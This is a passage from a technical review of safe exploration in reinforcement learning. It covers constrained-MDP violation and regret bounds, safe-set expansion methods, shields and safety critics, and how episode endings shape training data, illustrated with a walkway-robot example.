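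The agent does not need a list of safe actions, but its start state must allow some policy that never enters an unsafe state. As explained earlier, this excludes a robot with Gaussian noise in its motion. Over T = KH total steps, the total violation is at most on the order of √(ST) plus a term that does not depend on T. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(ST) growth in the worst case.

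The worst case is a state that is only just unsafe. If a state exceeds the threshold by g and the readings are noisy, the agent needs roughly 1/g² visits to be sure that the state is unsafe. Each visit adds g to the total harm, so the state contributes about 1/g before the agent learns to avoid it. A smaller excess therefore does more total harm, because the agent takes longer to detect it.

### Fixing the total in advance

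If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, the same calculation gives a total of about S divided by the gap, and Xiong and colleagues prove a bound that no longer grows with T. A fall on the walkway has a large gap because its sensor readings are clearly different from those of standing. A rule that the robot must not tilt more than 20 degrees has almost no gap, because a tilt of 20.1 degrees violates it.

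*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also keeps total constraint violation below a fixed amount, but under a different assumption. The agent knows that some policy has an expected cost of c₀, below the limit d, but doesn't know which policy. It learns under a limit slightly stricter than d, and shrinks this margin roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Over K episodes, the margins add up to about √K, which is enough to offset the √K of violation that learning errors would otherwise cause.

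Liu and colleagues bound the signed total, so the robot could still have dangerous episodes late in training if enough cautious ones offset them. The bound is also high, because although it doesn't depend on K, it grows as H⁵S³A/(d − c₀)².

A planner can also use the whole risk budget at the start. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. If the agent knows neither a safe policy nor its cost, it first learns both in an estimation phase, and its total violation stays below a constant. This would suit a walkway robot whose team can put a net under the walkway for the first few weeks.

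### Allowing no violations

A zero budget requires a safe baseline policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit d. Given that policy and the value of c₀, Liu and colleagues' other algorithm keeps every policy it runs within the limit by estimating reward optimistically and cost pessimistically.

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and averages the rewards, costs and next states that followed.
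2. It computes an error margin for each state and action, which shrinks as 1/√n after n tries.
3. It adds a multiple of this margin to the estimated reward, so actions with little data look attractive.
4. It also adds a multiple of the margin to the estimated cost, so the same actions look dangerous.
5. It computes the baseline's total cost from these raised estimates. If the result is at least halfway from c₀ to d, the agent runs the baseline for this episode.
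6. Otherwise, it takes all the policies whose raised cost is at most d, and runs the one with the highest raised reward.

Suppose the baseline on the walkway has a 1% chance of falling per episode, so c₀ = 0.01, d = 0.05 and the halfway point is 0.03. Early on, the baseline's estimated cost is 0.01 with an error margin of 0.05. The total of 0.06 is above the halfway point, so the robot runs the baseline. Once the margin is down to 0.015, the total is 0.025 and the robot may try other policies. A longer stride with an estimated cost of 0.02 and a margin of 0.02 is allowed because its total of 0.04 is below d. Running has the same estimated cost but a margin of 0.06, so the robot can't try it until that margin shrinks. Since margins shrink as 1/√n, halving one takes four times as much data.

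Step 4 treats an untried action as extremely dangerous, but the agent can still try it occasionally because the limit applies to an average. If the robot assumes that a new stride will certainly cause a fall, it can use the stride in 4% of episodes and the baseline in the rest, for an expected cost of 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.0496. This mixing is how a zero budget avoids the impossibility results for "never" rules. The baseline's margin limits how often the robot can try the stride. With c₀ = 0.03, it could do so in only about 2% of episodes.

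In practice the algorithm explores much less than that. Liu and colleagues' formula adds at least 1 + HS to the cost of an untried action. With H = 200 steps and S = 100 states, this is 20,001, so the robot could try the action in about two episodes in a million. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm and found that it did run the baseline for long stretches, and that regret grew linearly for a large number of samples.

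*DOPE* keeps the pessimism about cost but adds a second kind of optimism. The agent still raises the rewards of rarely tried actions, but it also plans with the most favourable model that fits its data, as in Efroni and colleagues' algorithm. This lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S. In Bura and colleagues' simulations, *DOPE* easily outperformed the earlier methods and did not violate the safety constraint.

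### Comparing the rates

| Result | What the agent knows at the start | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Some safe policy exists | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK) |
| Xiong and colleagues | It can avoid all unsafe states from the start state | √(ST), or constant in T if there is a gap | √(H²SAT) |
| Liu and colleagues, fixed total | The cost c₀ of a safe policy, but not the policy | Constant in K (signed) | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) |
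| Liu and colleagues, zero | A safe baseline policy and c₀ | 0 | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) |
| Bura and colleagues | A safe baseline policy and c₀ | 0 | H³S√(AK)/(d − c₀) |
| Li and colleagues | A safe baseline policy and its costs | 0 | Final policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√K |

Efroni and colleagues state their bound in terms of the number of possible transitions, so the table uses Liu and colleagues' conversion. The regret for Xiong and colleagues comes from their main theorem, which has H² where their abstract has H³.

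In every row that gives regret, it grows as the square root of training time, and √K of regret averages to a shortfall of 1/√K per episode. Reducing total violation from a slowly growing amount to zero therefore doesn't change how regret depends on K. However, the zero-violation regret bound that Liu and colleagues prove is larger than Efroni and colleagues' bound by a factor of H/(d − c₀). For the walkway, this factor is 200/0.04 = 5,000, and it doubles if the baseline's margin, d − c₀, halves.

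These expressions don't predict what happens in an actual run. With 100 states and 10 actions, Efroni and colleagues' bound is about 2.8 billion after 500 episodes, but a robot that earns at most 1 per step can lose no more than 100,000 in that time. The bound only falls below the maximum possible loss after about 400 billion episodes. Planners can use the rates to see which quantities make learning harder, but the choice of budget depends mainly on what they know beforehand. In a simulator, a growing total of violations is fine. On the real walkway, a team has little reason to allow any violations if it has a trusted baseline. Otherwise, it has to accept some violations or get a baseline first.

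### When strictness costs samples

We can also measure how much a safety constraint slows learning by counting the samples an agent needs before it can return a good policy. A good policy may fall short in reward by up to ε. The *relaxed* version of the problem also lets the policy exceed the cost limit by up to ε, while the *strict* version allows no excess.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani et al., 2022) shows that the relaxed version takes about as many samples as a problem without constraints, if the agent can sample any state and action from a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends this to an agent that has to reach states by acting. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² samples for the relaxed version, which matches the lower bound for problems without constraints. The strict version takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²),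 where ζ is how far below the limit the safest policy stays.

The strict version therefore takes H²/ζ² times as many samples. To be sure of respecting the limit despite errors in its estimates, the agent has to aim below it by some buffer b. It can create this buffer by using the safest policy in a fraction b/ζ of episodes, each of which loses at most H in reward. To keep the total loss below ε, b can be at most εζ/H. The agent then has to estimate costs to within εζ/H instead of ε, which takes (H/ζ)² times as much data because errors shrink as 1/√n with n samples. With H = 200 and ζ = 0.04, the factor is 25 million, the square of the 5,000 above. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/ζ² for tasks that continue without being divided into episodes.

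*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict this. In reward-free learning, the agent explores without a reward signal so that it can later find a good policy for any reward it is given. Huang and colleagues require every exploration policy to stay within the cost limit, and the final policy must also stay within one. Up to constant factors, their algorithms need no more samples than the best algorithms without constraints.

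This is partly because the unconstrained task already takes many samples, since an agent that has to prepare for every possible reward must explore everywhere. The assumptions explain most of the rest. The agent knows the cost function and a baseline policy that is safe by some margin, and for every limit set, some policy stays below it by at least a fixed minimum amount. The analysis treats any factor that depends only on these margins as a constant.

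The algorithm always runs the policy it is most uncertain about among those whose worst plausible cost is within the limit. It also sets aside part of the limit for random actions. For example, if the robot acts at random with probability 0.005 on each of two steps, the random actions add at most 0.01 to its chance of falling, so the rest of the policy has to keep that chance below 0.04.

The robot can still learn about policies that are too dangerous to run in full by mixing them with the baseline. Huang and colleagues measure uncertainty so that a mixture containing 4% of a risky policy has at least 4% of that policy's uncertainty. Once the robot has reduced the uncertainty of every permitted mixture to a given level, the risky policy's uncertainty can be at most 25 times that level. That factor doesn't grow with the number of states, but making the estimates 25 times as accurate could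 take 625 times as much data.

### Expanding a known safe set

The bounds so far treat every state separately, so data about one plank say nothing about the next. If nearby states carry similar risk, an agent can do better by starting from a set of states it knows are safe and extending the set outwards. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to the data that gives an estimate and an error bar for every state.
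2. Admit a new state only if its risk is acceptable even at the bad end of the error bar, and the agent can get there and back through admitted states.
3. Go to the admitted state with the widest error bar, preferring those next to states that might turn out to be safe.
4. Take new readings there and go back to step 1.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give formulas that are simple enough to work through by hand. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least h. The agent knows a constant L such that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. It estimates g(s) by averaging the readings within a distance λ. With n such readings, equally weighted, the error bar is

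β = Lλ + (σ/n) √(1 + n) √( 2 ln( (2S/δ) √(1 + n) ) )

where σ measures the noise and δ is the permitted chance that any error bar is ever wrong. The first term allows for the readings coming from slightly different places, so it doesn't shrink with more data. The second allows for noise and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If l(s) is the estimate minus β, the agent can certify any state within a distance of (l(s) − h)/L of s.

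The walkway has 40 planks, one every 25 cm, and their spare strength falls by at most 10 kg per metre. The planks up to the two-metre mark are known to be safe. The gauge now has noise of σ = 2 kg, and the planner uses h = 0, λ = 0.1 m and δ = 0.05. The robot takes 16 readings at two metres, which average 20 kg.

- The error bar is 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 kg, so the plank has at least 16.8 kg to spare.
- At 10 kg per metre, everything within 1.68 m is safe. This certifies six more planks, up to the 3.5 m mark, which the robot adds one after another because it can only step from one plank to the next.
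- With a single reading of 20 kg, the error bar would have been 12.1 kg and the robot could have certified only three planks.

The robot then walks to the 3.5 m mark, where its error bar is wide, and takes another 16 readings. If they average 12 kg, it can certify three more planks, up to 4.25 m. If they average only 5 kg, the lower bound is 1.8 kg, which covers 18 cm and doesn't reach the next plank, so the robot has to stay where it is until it has about 34 readings. Expansion slows near the limit because telling safe from unsafe takes the most data there.

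### From SafeOpt to sampled models

The method comes from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each input an estimate and an error bar that narrows near the data. Murali and colleagues point out that SafeOpt can test any input it has certified as safe, in any order, whereas a robot has to travel between states. Later work on Markov decision processes also required the agent to be able to reach a state and return from it, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had to.

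*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) applies the idea to whole policies instead of states. The agent keeps a set of dynamics models that fit its data and computes the highest expected cost of each safe policy under any of these models. It adds a new policy to the safe set if that policy acts similarly enough to one already in the set. For example, if d = 0.05 and a policy in the set has an expected cost of at most 0.03, the agent can add any policy whose actions are similar enough to raise that cost by at most 0.02.

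For a fixed number of episodes, *ActSafe* ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy leads through the least understood states. It then maximises reward within the safe set it has built up. The two stages are separate because an agent that only follows reward may never expand its safe set in the right direction. If the fastest way over the walkway lies beyond a stretch with no reward, for example, the robot may never certify that stretch as safe. As and colleagues prove that *ActSafe* stays safe and finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They also built a version for camera images and report that it had significantly fewer violations than other methods on standard benchmarks.

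Two 2026 methods address weaknesses of this design. Wendl and colleagues object that *ActSafe* may earn very little reward while it explores. In their method, the robot runs its new policy and checks each action before taking it. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then switching to the safe baseline policy. If the total reaches d, it switches to the baseline instead of taking the action. Near the middle of the walkway the total might be 0.03, so the robot carries on, and near the edge it might be 0.07, so the baseline takes over. The robot can go to places the baseline would avoid, as long as the baseline could still keep the estimated total below d from there. Wendl and colleagues also prove a bound on total regret, which covers the reward lost during exploration as well as the final result.

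Vignola and colleagues object that nobody can compute the worst case over all plausible models, so practical versions use shortcuts that lose the guarantee. They instead draw a limited number of random models and require the policy to stay within a slightly tightened limit in every one. This is safe if at least one sampled model is close enough to the real dynamics. Suppose a sample has an 8.2% chance of being close in any one dimension of the state. With two dimensions, the chance of being close in both is 0.67%, and about 440 samples give 95% confidence that at least one is close. With 20 dimensions, the same confidence takes more than 10²² samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very large but say far fewer samples are enough in practice. For a legged robot, then, the evidence for safety would come more from experiments than from the proof.

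### A test on Martian terrain

Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, in a simulation of a rover on real elevation data from Mars. The rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees, which covered one-sixth of the map. They compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method that uses Gaussian processes and stops expanding its safe set early if the best policy already stays inside it.

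| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time maximising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

Murali and colleagues describe the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has 1,600 cells, of which only about 1,330 can be safe. The reported total of 1,979 certified states exceeds both figures. Either the grid was larger than stated or the total doesn't count distinct cells, so the claim of nearly three times as many safe states needs checking. The early stopping rule also lowers SNO-MDP's total.

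CoLSAFE-MDP takes less computing time than a Gaussian process because it only updates a few running totals for the cells near each new reading. The work of updating a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long. In exchange, CoLSAFE-MDP expands more cautiously and needs more steps. This is a good trade for a simulated rover, which can easily take extra steps, but for a robot on a real walkway, every extra step carries some risk, which may outweigh the computing time saved.

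### When the error bars are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the true values lie within the error bars. The probability δ accounts for unlucky noise in the readings, but not for a wrong value of L or a wrong assumption about how smooth the dynamics are. Suppose one stretch of the walkway is rotten and loses 15 kg per metre instead of 10. From its readings at two metres, the robot would still certify everything up to 3.5 m, where the planks could be 2.5 kg too weak to hold it.

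Murali and colleagues never let a certified state lose its status, because each new error bar can only narrow the previous one. This is sensible if every earlier bar was right, but if one was too optimistic, new readings may not correct the error. A planner could check whether the first readings at each newly certified state fall inside the predicted range, and stop the expansion when they don't.

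Neural networks make this harder because no formula gives correct error bars for their predictions. Wendl et al. and As et al. both suggest recalibration, which adjusts the error bars until they match the errors on observed data. But those data come from states the robot has already visited, and the safety of its next step depends on the error bars in states just beyond those.

Overly wide error bars are safer, but they can stop learning altogether, as in the runs where Liu and colleagues' algorithm kept returning to the baseline. A planner who is unsure of L should err on the high side and accept slower expansion, because the robot can recover from a delay more easily than from a fall.

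## Blocking risky actions and what that does to the data

The methods described so far choose a whole policy, or a set of states, that is safe enough to try. Many practical systems check one action at a time instead. The policy proposes an action, and a filter either lets the robot carry it out or makes the policy choose again. The filter can be a shield computed from a model or a safety critic trained on earlier falls.

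Filters reduce falls, and they also change what goes into the replay buffer. The robot gets further along the walkway, so the buffer gains records from there. But it gains no records of the actions the filter blocks, including any blocked by mistake.

### Computing a shield from a partial model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for agents that cannot observe their full state. For example, a robot on a foggy walkway may know only that it is in one of several places. The engineer has to list every possible outcome of each action, but not the probabilities.

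1. It keeps a set of all the states the robot could be in. After each action, it replaces the set with every state that could follow, and removes those that contradict the robot's latest observation.
2. Before training, it works out which of these sets are *winning*. A set is winning if a single plan works from every state in it, never entering an unsafe state and reaching the goal with probability 1.
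3. At each step of training, it allows an action only if every set that could follow is also winning.

Suppose the walkway is five cells wide, a sideways step moves the robot one or two cells, and the robot can't tell whether it is in the second or third cell from the left. A step left from the second cell could take it off the edge, so the shield blocks that step, although it would be safe from the third. A step right leaves the robot in the third, fourth or fifth cell. The shield allows it if a single plan is safe from all three cells.

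The guarantee holds if the list of possible outcomes is exactly right, whatever their probabilities are. If the list includes outcomes that can't happen, a shield that only has to avoid unsafe states still prevents every violation, though it may block more than necessary. The guarantee no longer applies if the list omits a possible outcome. As with other "never" rules, Gaussian noise in the robot's motion would leave the robot with no allowed actions, so such a shield suits problems where each action has a limited number of outcomes. Carr and colleagues' tasks had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took less than three minutes to compute.

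### Training with the shield and then removing it

The six tasks all took place on grids. Two involved crossing hazardous ground with unreliable movement, and two involved reaching a goal without meeting moving robots. In the others, the agent had to catch a robot before it escaped, or collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones. The main experiment used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that learns from complete episodes, and trained it for 5,000 episodes. These are average violations across the six tasks:

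| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label the figures as violations per episode, but they must be totals, because an episode can contain at most one violation. This means that 63% of training episodes without a shield ended in a violation.

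The sudden version removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations happened in the remaining 4,000, almost one for every two episodes. The policy had learned to choose well among the allowed actions but had no experience of the others, because even a shield that is right about every action keeps the bad ones out of the policy's training data.

The gradual version applies the shield with probability p and lowers p from 1 to 0. The agent occasionally takes an action the shield would have blocked, gets a penalty, and learns from it, while the shield still stops most of the others. The total of 27 depends partly on how fast p falls, since lowering it more slowly protects more episodes. The drop from 502 to 5 after training is better evidence that the policy itself had learned to avoid the hazards.

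Blocking unsafe actions worked better than only telling the agent which actions were safe. In the *Obstacle* task, one agent received the shield's list of allowed actions as an extra input but could ignore it. It did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations.

### Longer episodes, and fewer of them

*Obstacle* is a maze of traps. An unshielded agent acting at random lasted about 12 steps before crashing, and 95% of its attempts failed. A shielded agent acting at random couldn't crash and took about 47 steps to reach the goal, so it collected examples of success before it had learned anything.

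The comparison depends on whether the planner counts training in episodes or steps. At those lengths, 5,000 episodes give the shielded agent 235,000 steps of data and the unshielded agent 60,000. With a fixed 100,000 steps, the shielded agent would get about 2,100 episodes and the unshielded one about 8,300. Carr and colleagues counted REINFORCE's training in episodes, which favours the shield, but they also saw gains with algorithms whose training they counted in steps.

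The shield helped much less in *Evade*, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. Random play reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so rewards were still rare. The shield seldom blocked any actions, and those it did block had only a very small chance of causing a collision.

A shield can even make results worse if episodes are too short. In *Refuel*, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and its movement is partly random. The shield makes the rover go back and recharge just before it could stray too far from a charging station, so crossing may take several attempts. Carr and colleagues found that when episodes were limited to 13 steps, an unshielded agent could often take the risk and finish, while the shielded agent never reached the goal. The difference faded with longer episodes. A planner who adds a shield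 to the walkway robot should therefore check that the robot can still cross within 200 steps.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, found a related drawback when training has a fixed number of steps. Their shield needs no model in advance. It builds one from the agent's records, merges situations that have led to the same results, and blocks an action if it can lead to harm according to the merged model. The shield can therefore block an action the agent has never tried in exactly that situation. It allows any action about which the model has no information.

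Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 runs of each. It had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing task, but only about 20% in *GridWorld*, where the agent has to avoid a robot that moves at random. In most tasks, the shielded agents needed about as many steps as the others to reach a given level of performance. They needed more in *GridWorld* and *SideWalk*, a task about staying off a road. Waga and colleagues think this is because preventing failures makes episodes longer, so the same number of episodes takes more steps.

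The final controllers were also worse with the shield in the same two tasks. Average reward in *GridWorld* was 0.07 with the shield and 0.37 without it, and in *SideWalk* it was 0.67 with the shield and 0.93 without it. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield blocked useful exploration when it merged different situations. But these two tasks also had the shortest training, at 100,000 steps compared with 200,000 to 500,000 for the rest. Some of the gap could be because training stopped too early for agents with longer episodes, and the results don't separate the two causes.

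### Using a safety critic as a filter

A safety critic needs no list of possible outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, uses the training target described earlier, which in symbols is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where I(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The filter then changes the policy's probabilities:

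π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the policy picks a short step with probability 50%, a long stride with 30% and a step along the edge with 20%, and the critic scores them 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. With ε = 0.2, the robot takes the short step 62.5% of the time and the long stride 37.5%. With ε = 0.05, it takes only the short step, so no long strides from that state enter the buffer. The same effect kept the stricter agent off the bridge in the earlier lava experiment.

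The discount factor makes the threshold differ from the chance of falling in an episode. If γ = 0.9 and a fall is certain to happen k steps from now, the score is 0.9ᵏ. A threshold of 0.2 therefore blocks an action that leads to a certain fall up to 15 steps later, but allows one that leads to a certain fall 16 steps later. Discounting also lowers the score for small risks that add up. The walkway robot that explores freely has a 2% chance of falling at each step, which gives a score of about 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 would block nothing, yet this robot falls in about 98% of episodes before the 200-step limit. A planner therefore has to choose γ and ε together.

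The score also depends on what the robot does next. If the buffer is full of records from an early, random policy, even a careful step can look dangerous because reckless steps followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the critic then overestimates risk, so they score each action assuming the filter will also check every later one. They also train the critic on recent runs of the filtered policy.

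SQRL moves on to a harder task after the practice phase in which its critic learns from failures. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. A simulated hand learned to rotate a cube by a small angle and then by a larger one. With the filter, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the filter was more cautious than the task required, and an agent without it performed the rotation better.

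Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic without a separate practice phase. To make up for its lack of experience, they deliberately make it overestimate danger. Training minimises the usual error plus this term:

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of the policy's proposals)

The term raises the scores of actions that the policy proposes and lowers the scores of actions already in the buffer. The two effects cancel out if the policy proposes what the robot has been doing, but the score rises if it proposes something new.

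The filter's threshold also depends on the recent failure rate. It is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the failure rate the planner allows and V is the rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and V = 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If more than 3% of the previous round's episodes failed, the threshold becomes negative and no action passes. The robot then takes the lowest-scoring of up to 100 actions drawn from the policy.

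When some actions pass, this method still takes the one with the lowest score. SQRL instead samples from the passing actions using the policy's probabilities, and during its practice phase it is more likely to choose actions just below the threshold. Two filters with the same critic and threshold can therefore collect quite different data, and always taking the safest action gives the least information about where the boundary lies.

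In five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Lowering χ reduced failures further but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, the robots had quite a few failures at first, because an untrained critic can't detect danger. The failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. The walkway robot's whole training run is that long, so a critic trained from scratch might not become reliable in time.

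Another design gives control to a second policy when danger rises. *Leave No Trace*, a 2017 method that Srinivasan and colleagues build on, trains one policy for the task and another to return the robot to its starting states. The return policy takes over when its estimated chance of getting the robot back drops too low. Wendl and colleagues' 2026 method likewise hands control to a safe baseline policy. Takeovers add records of recoveries to the buffer, and a filter that only rejects actions may never collect such records.

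### When the filter blocks a safe action

A robot that underrates a danger tends to correct the mistake by experiencing the harm. But if its critic wrongly rates a safe action as dangerous, the robot never tries the action and so never collects the data that would lower the score. Such mistakes can last for the rest of training, although a neural network may correct some of them by generalising from similar actions that the filter allows. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' extra term works against this correction, because it keeps raising an action's danger score for as long as the policy proposes the action and the filter rejects it.

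Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, observed an agent that got stuck in this way. The agent can see which cells within two steps are unsafe, but doesn't know where its actions lead. It counts the outcomes of each action, and uses the counts to estimate the chance of entering an unsafe cell within the next few steps. It allows an action if

average estimated risk + √( V × C / (1 − C) ) ≤ the risk limit

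where V is the variance of the estimate and C is the confidence the agent requires. At C = 0.9, for example, the agent adds three standard deviations. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest average risk.

Suppose a robot is one cell from the edge and has five actions: a step in each of four directions, or standing still. It starts by assuming that every action is equally likely to have any of the five outcomes, so each seems to have a 20% chance of taking it over the edge. With a limit of 1%, no action passes, and the robot picks one at random. If it chooses to stand still and stays in place, the estimated risk of standing still drops to one in six, or 16.7%. The other estimates remain at 20%, so it stands still again, which lowers the estimate for standing still further. After it has stood still 95 times without harm, that estimate reaches 1%, and the robot has never tried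 stepping away from the edge.

In Mitta and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to cross a slippery bridge on a 20 by 20 grid. Each action had a 96% chance of working as intended. One agent chose to stay put the first time it came near an unsafe cell, and kept doing so on later visits until it slipped off. These are the averages for ten agents with five actions each:

| Initial belief and risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
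|---|---|---|---|
| No information, 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| No information, 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| Roughly correct, 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate, 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate, 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for failure | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

An agent with no information was *less* safe under the stricter limit, where about 28% of episodes ended in failure, compared with 11% under the looser limit. The stricter limit kept the agent near hazards and prevented it from learning how to leave.

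Overestimating danger isn't always harmful, though. The roughly correct agents put the chance of slipping in a particular direction at 6.25%, when it was 1%. They kept one cell further from the unsafe area than the accurate agents did and failed far less often, but made slightly fewer crossings. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the same belief and limit produced only about 18 crossings in 500 episodes, with 15 failures. The other 468 or so episodes must have run to their 400-step limit, so nearly all the data came from episodes in which the agent neither crossed nor failed. With a limit of 33%, the agents crossed 445 times and failed 39 times.

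Mitta and colleagues also used a simplified Pacman game to test whether looking further ahead helps. An agent that estimated risk over two steps failed in 77 of 311 episodes, and one that looked three steps ahead failed in 68 of 275, or about 25% in both cases. With such similar rates and only one agent per setting, the experiment gives no good evidence that the extra step made play safer. The filter clearly helped, since an agent without it failed in all 1,500 episodes.

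Excessive blocking does the most damage when rewards are rare. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) studies a filter that learns from related tasks which actions tend to be bad. The filter flags any action that scores below the average for the current state, and replaces a flagged action 95% of the time. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one action is always below average, so the filter would flag an action even for a robot in the middle of a wide, empty floor, where no action could hurt it.

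They tested this filter in three grid worlds with lava, where the only reward was at the goal. The filtered agent stayed near its starting point and earned no reward. Agents without a filter found the goal but stepped into lava far more often.

Doan and colleagues then added a check on the state. A neural network turns each image of the grid into a list of 50 numbers and is trained to place safe and dangerous states far apart. The action filter runs only if the current state is close to dangerous states the agent has met before. With this check, the agent explored the whole grid and earned the highest reward in two of the three worlds. It had more violations than with the original filter, but many fewer than the unfiltered agents. Each setting had only three runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

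Some extra violations were to be expected, because an agent that stays near the start rarely encounters lava. Counting violations alone would make the original filter look best, so the planner also has to look at how much of the environment the agent reached.

### Getting blocked actions back into the data

One remedy is to block only actions that lead to dead ends, which are states from which the robot can no longer avoid harm. The edge of the walkway is dangerous but not a dead end, because the robot can step back. This filter lets the robot walk along the edge and blocks only the step off it, so the buffer fills with records from the place where they are most useful to the critic. Carr and colleagues' shield works this way, except that it also blocks states from which the robot could never reach the goal.

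*Safe padding*, which Waga and colleagues used for comparison, intervenes much earlier because it treats a state as unsafe if even one action there could cause harm. They found that this often left the agent with no safe action, in which case it explored as if it had no filter. Blocking too many actions can therefore leave the agent unprotected, as well as limiting the data it collects.

Setting the boundary at dead ends requires the robot to recover correctly every time. It also requires a good estimate of which states are dead ends. Mitta and colleagues already assume that the agent will follow its current action with the safest actions it knows, but their agent still got stuck because its beliefs about those actions were wrong.

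Gradual relaxation can correct some wrong beliefs. In Carr and colleagues' version, the probability of applying the shield falls to zero, so the agent can eventually try every blocked action. This suits a simulator, or a task where the planner can accept a few violations. Mitta and colleagues instead lower the required confidence C each time the agent returns to a state. That shrinks the safety margin, but the average estimated risk must still be below the limit. If the limit is 1%, an untried action with an estimated risk of 20% stays blocked however low C gets. The method also counts visits to the state instead of tries of the action, so the agent can become less cautious about an action without having learned anything new about it.

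On a real walkway, a team could instead run occasional supervised trials. The robot would wear a harness and carry out a small random share of the blocked actions, and the team would add the results to the buffer. SQRL's practice phase is similar, but it favours actions just below the threshold, so it may never test a safe action that the critic scores far above the threshold. A mentor like the one Plaut and colleagues describe could also demonstrate blocked actions. None of these studies measured how well such trials correct a filter, but the number of trials needed is easy to estimate.

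If the limit is a 20% chance of falling, 14 trials in a row without a fall show with 95% confidence that an action is within it. For a limit of 5%, it takes 59. An action with a true risk of 1% would have about a 45% chance of causing at least one fall in those 59 trials, so the test would often reject an action that the planner is meant to allow. Testing every blocked action this way would take too long, so the team can log each rejection with its score and start with the actions that the policy often proposes but the robot has rarely tried.

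## Deciding when an episode ends

The rule for ending an episode changes which part of the task the robot's data come from, whereas a filter changes which actions it takes. On the walkway, the robot returns to the start after it falls or reaches the 200-step cap, so each ending leads to more records from the first few metres.

### How long an episode lasts

Suppose the robot has a chance p of falling at each step, and the cap is T steps. It always takes the first step, takes the second with probability 1 − p, and the third with probability (1 − p)². The expected length of an episode is the sum of these probabilities:

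1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p

With T = 200, this gives 49 steps for the robot that explores freely (p = 2%) and 165 for the robot with a filter (p = 0.2%). The table shows what each robot would collect in 100,000 steps if the buffer gains five danger states before each fall.

| | Free exploration, 2% | With a filter, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode length | 49 steps | 165 steps |
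| Episodes | 2,036 | 606 |
| Falls | 2,000 | 200 |
| Episodes that survive 150 steps | 98 | 449 |
| Records from after step 150 | 3,100 | 21,400 |
| Danger states recorded | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Exploring with the safety filter gives about seven times as much data from late in the task but a tenth as many examples of danger. Most of the lost examples come from early in the task. After step 150, the robot falls about 63 times without the filter and about 43 times with it. These counts are close because the robot rarely gets that far without the filter. A planner who needs data on hazards late in the task therefore loses few examples by using it.

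The number of falls is p times the number of steps, regardless of the cap. The cap also has little effect on the average episode length of a robot that falls often. Raising it to 400 would lengthen the free explorer's average episode from 49 steps to 50, since fewer than 2% of its episodes reach step 200.

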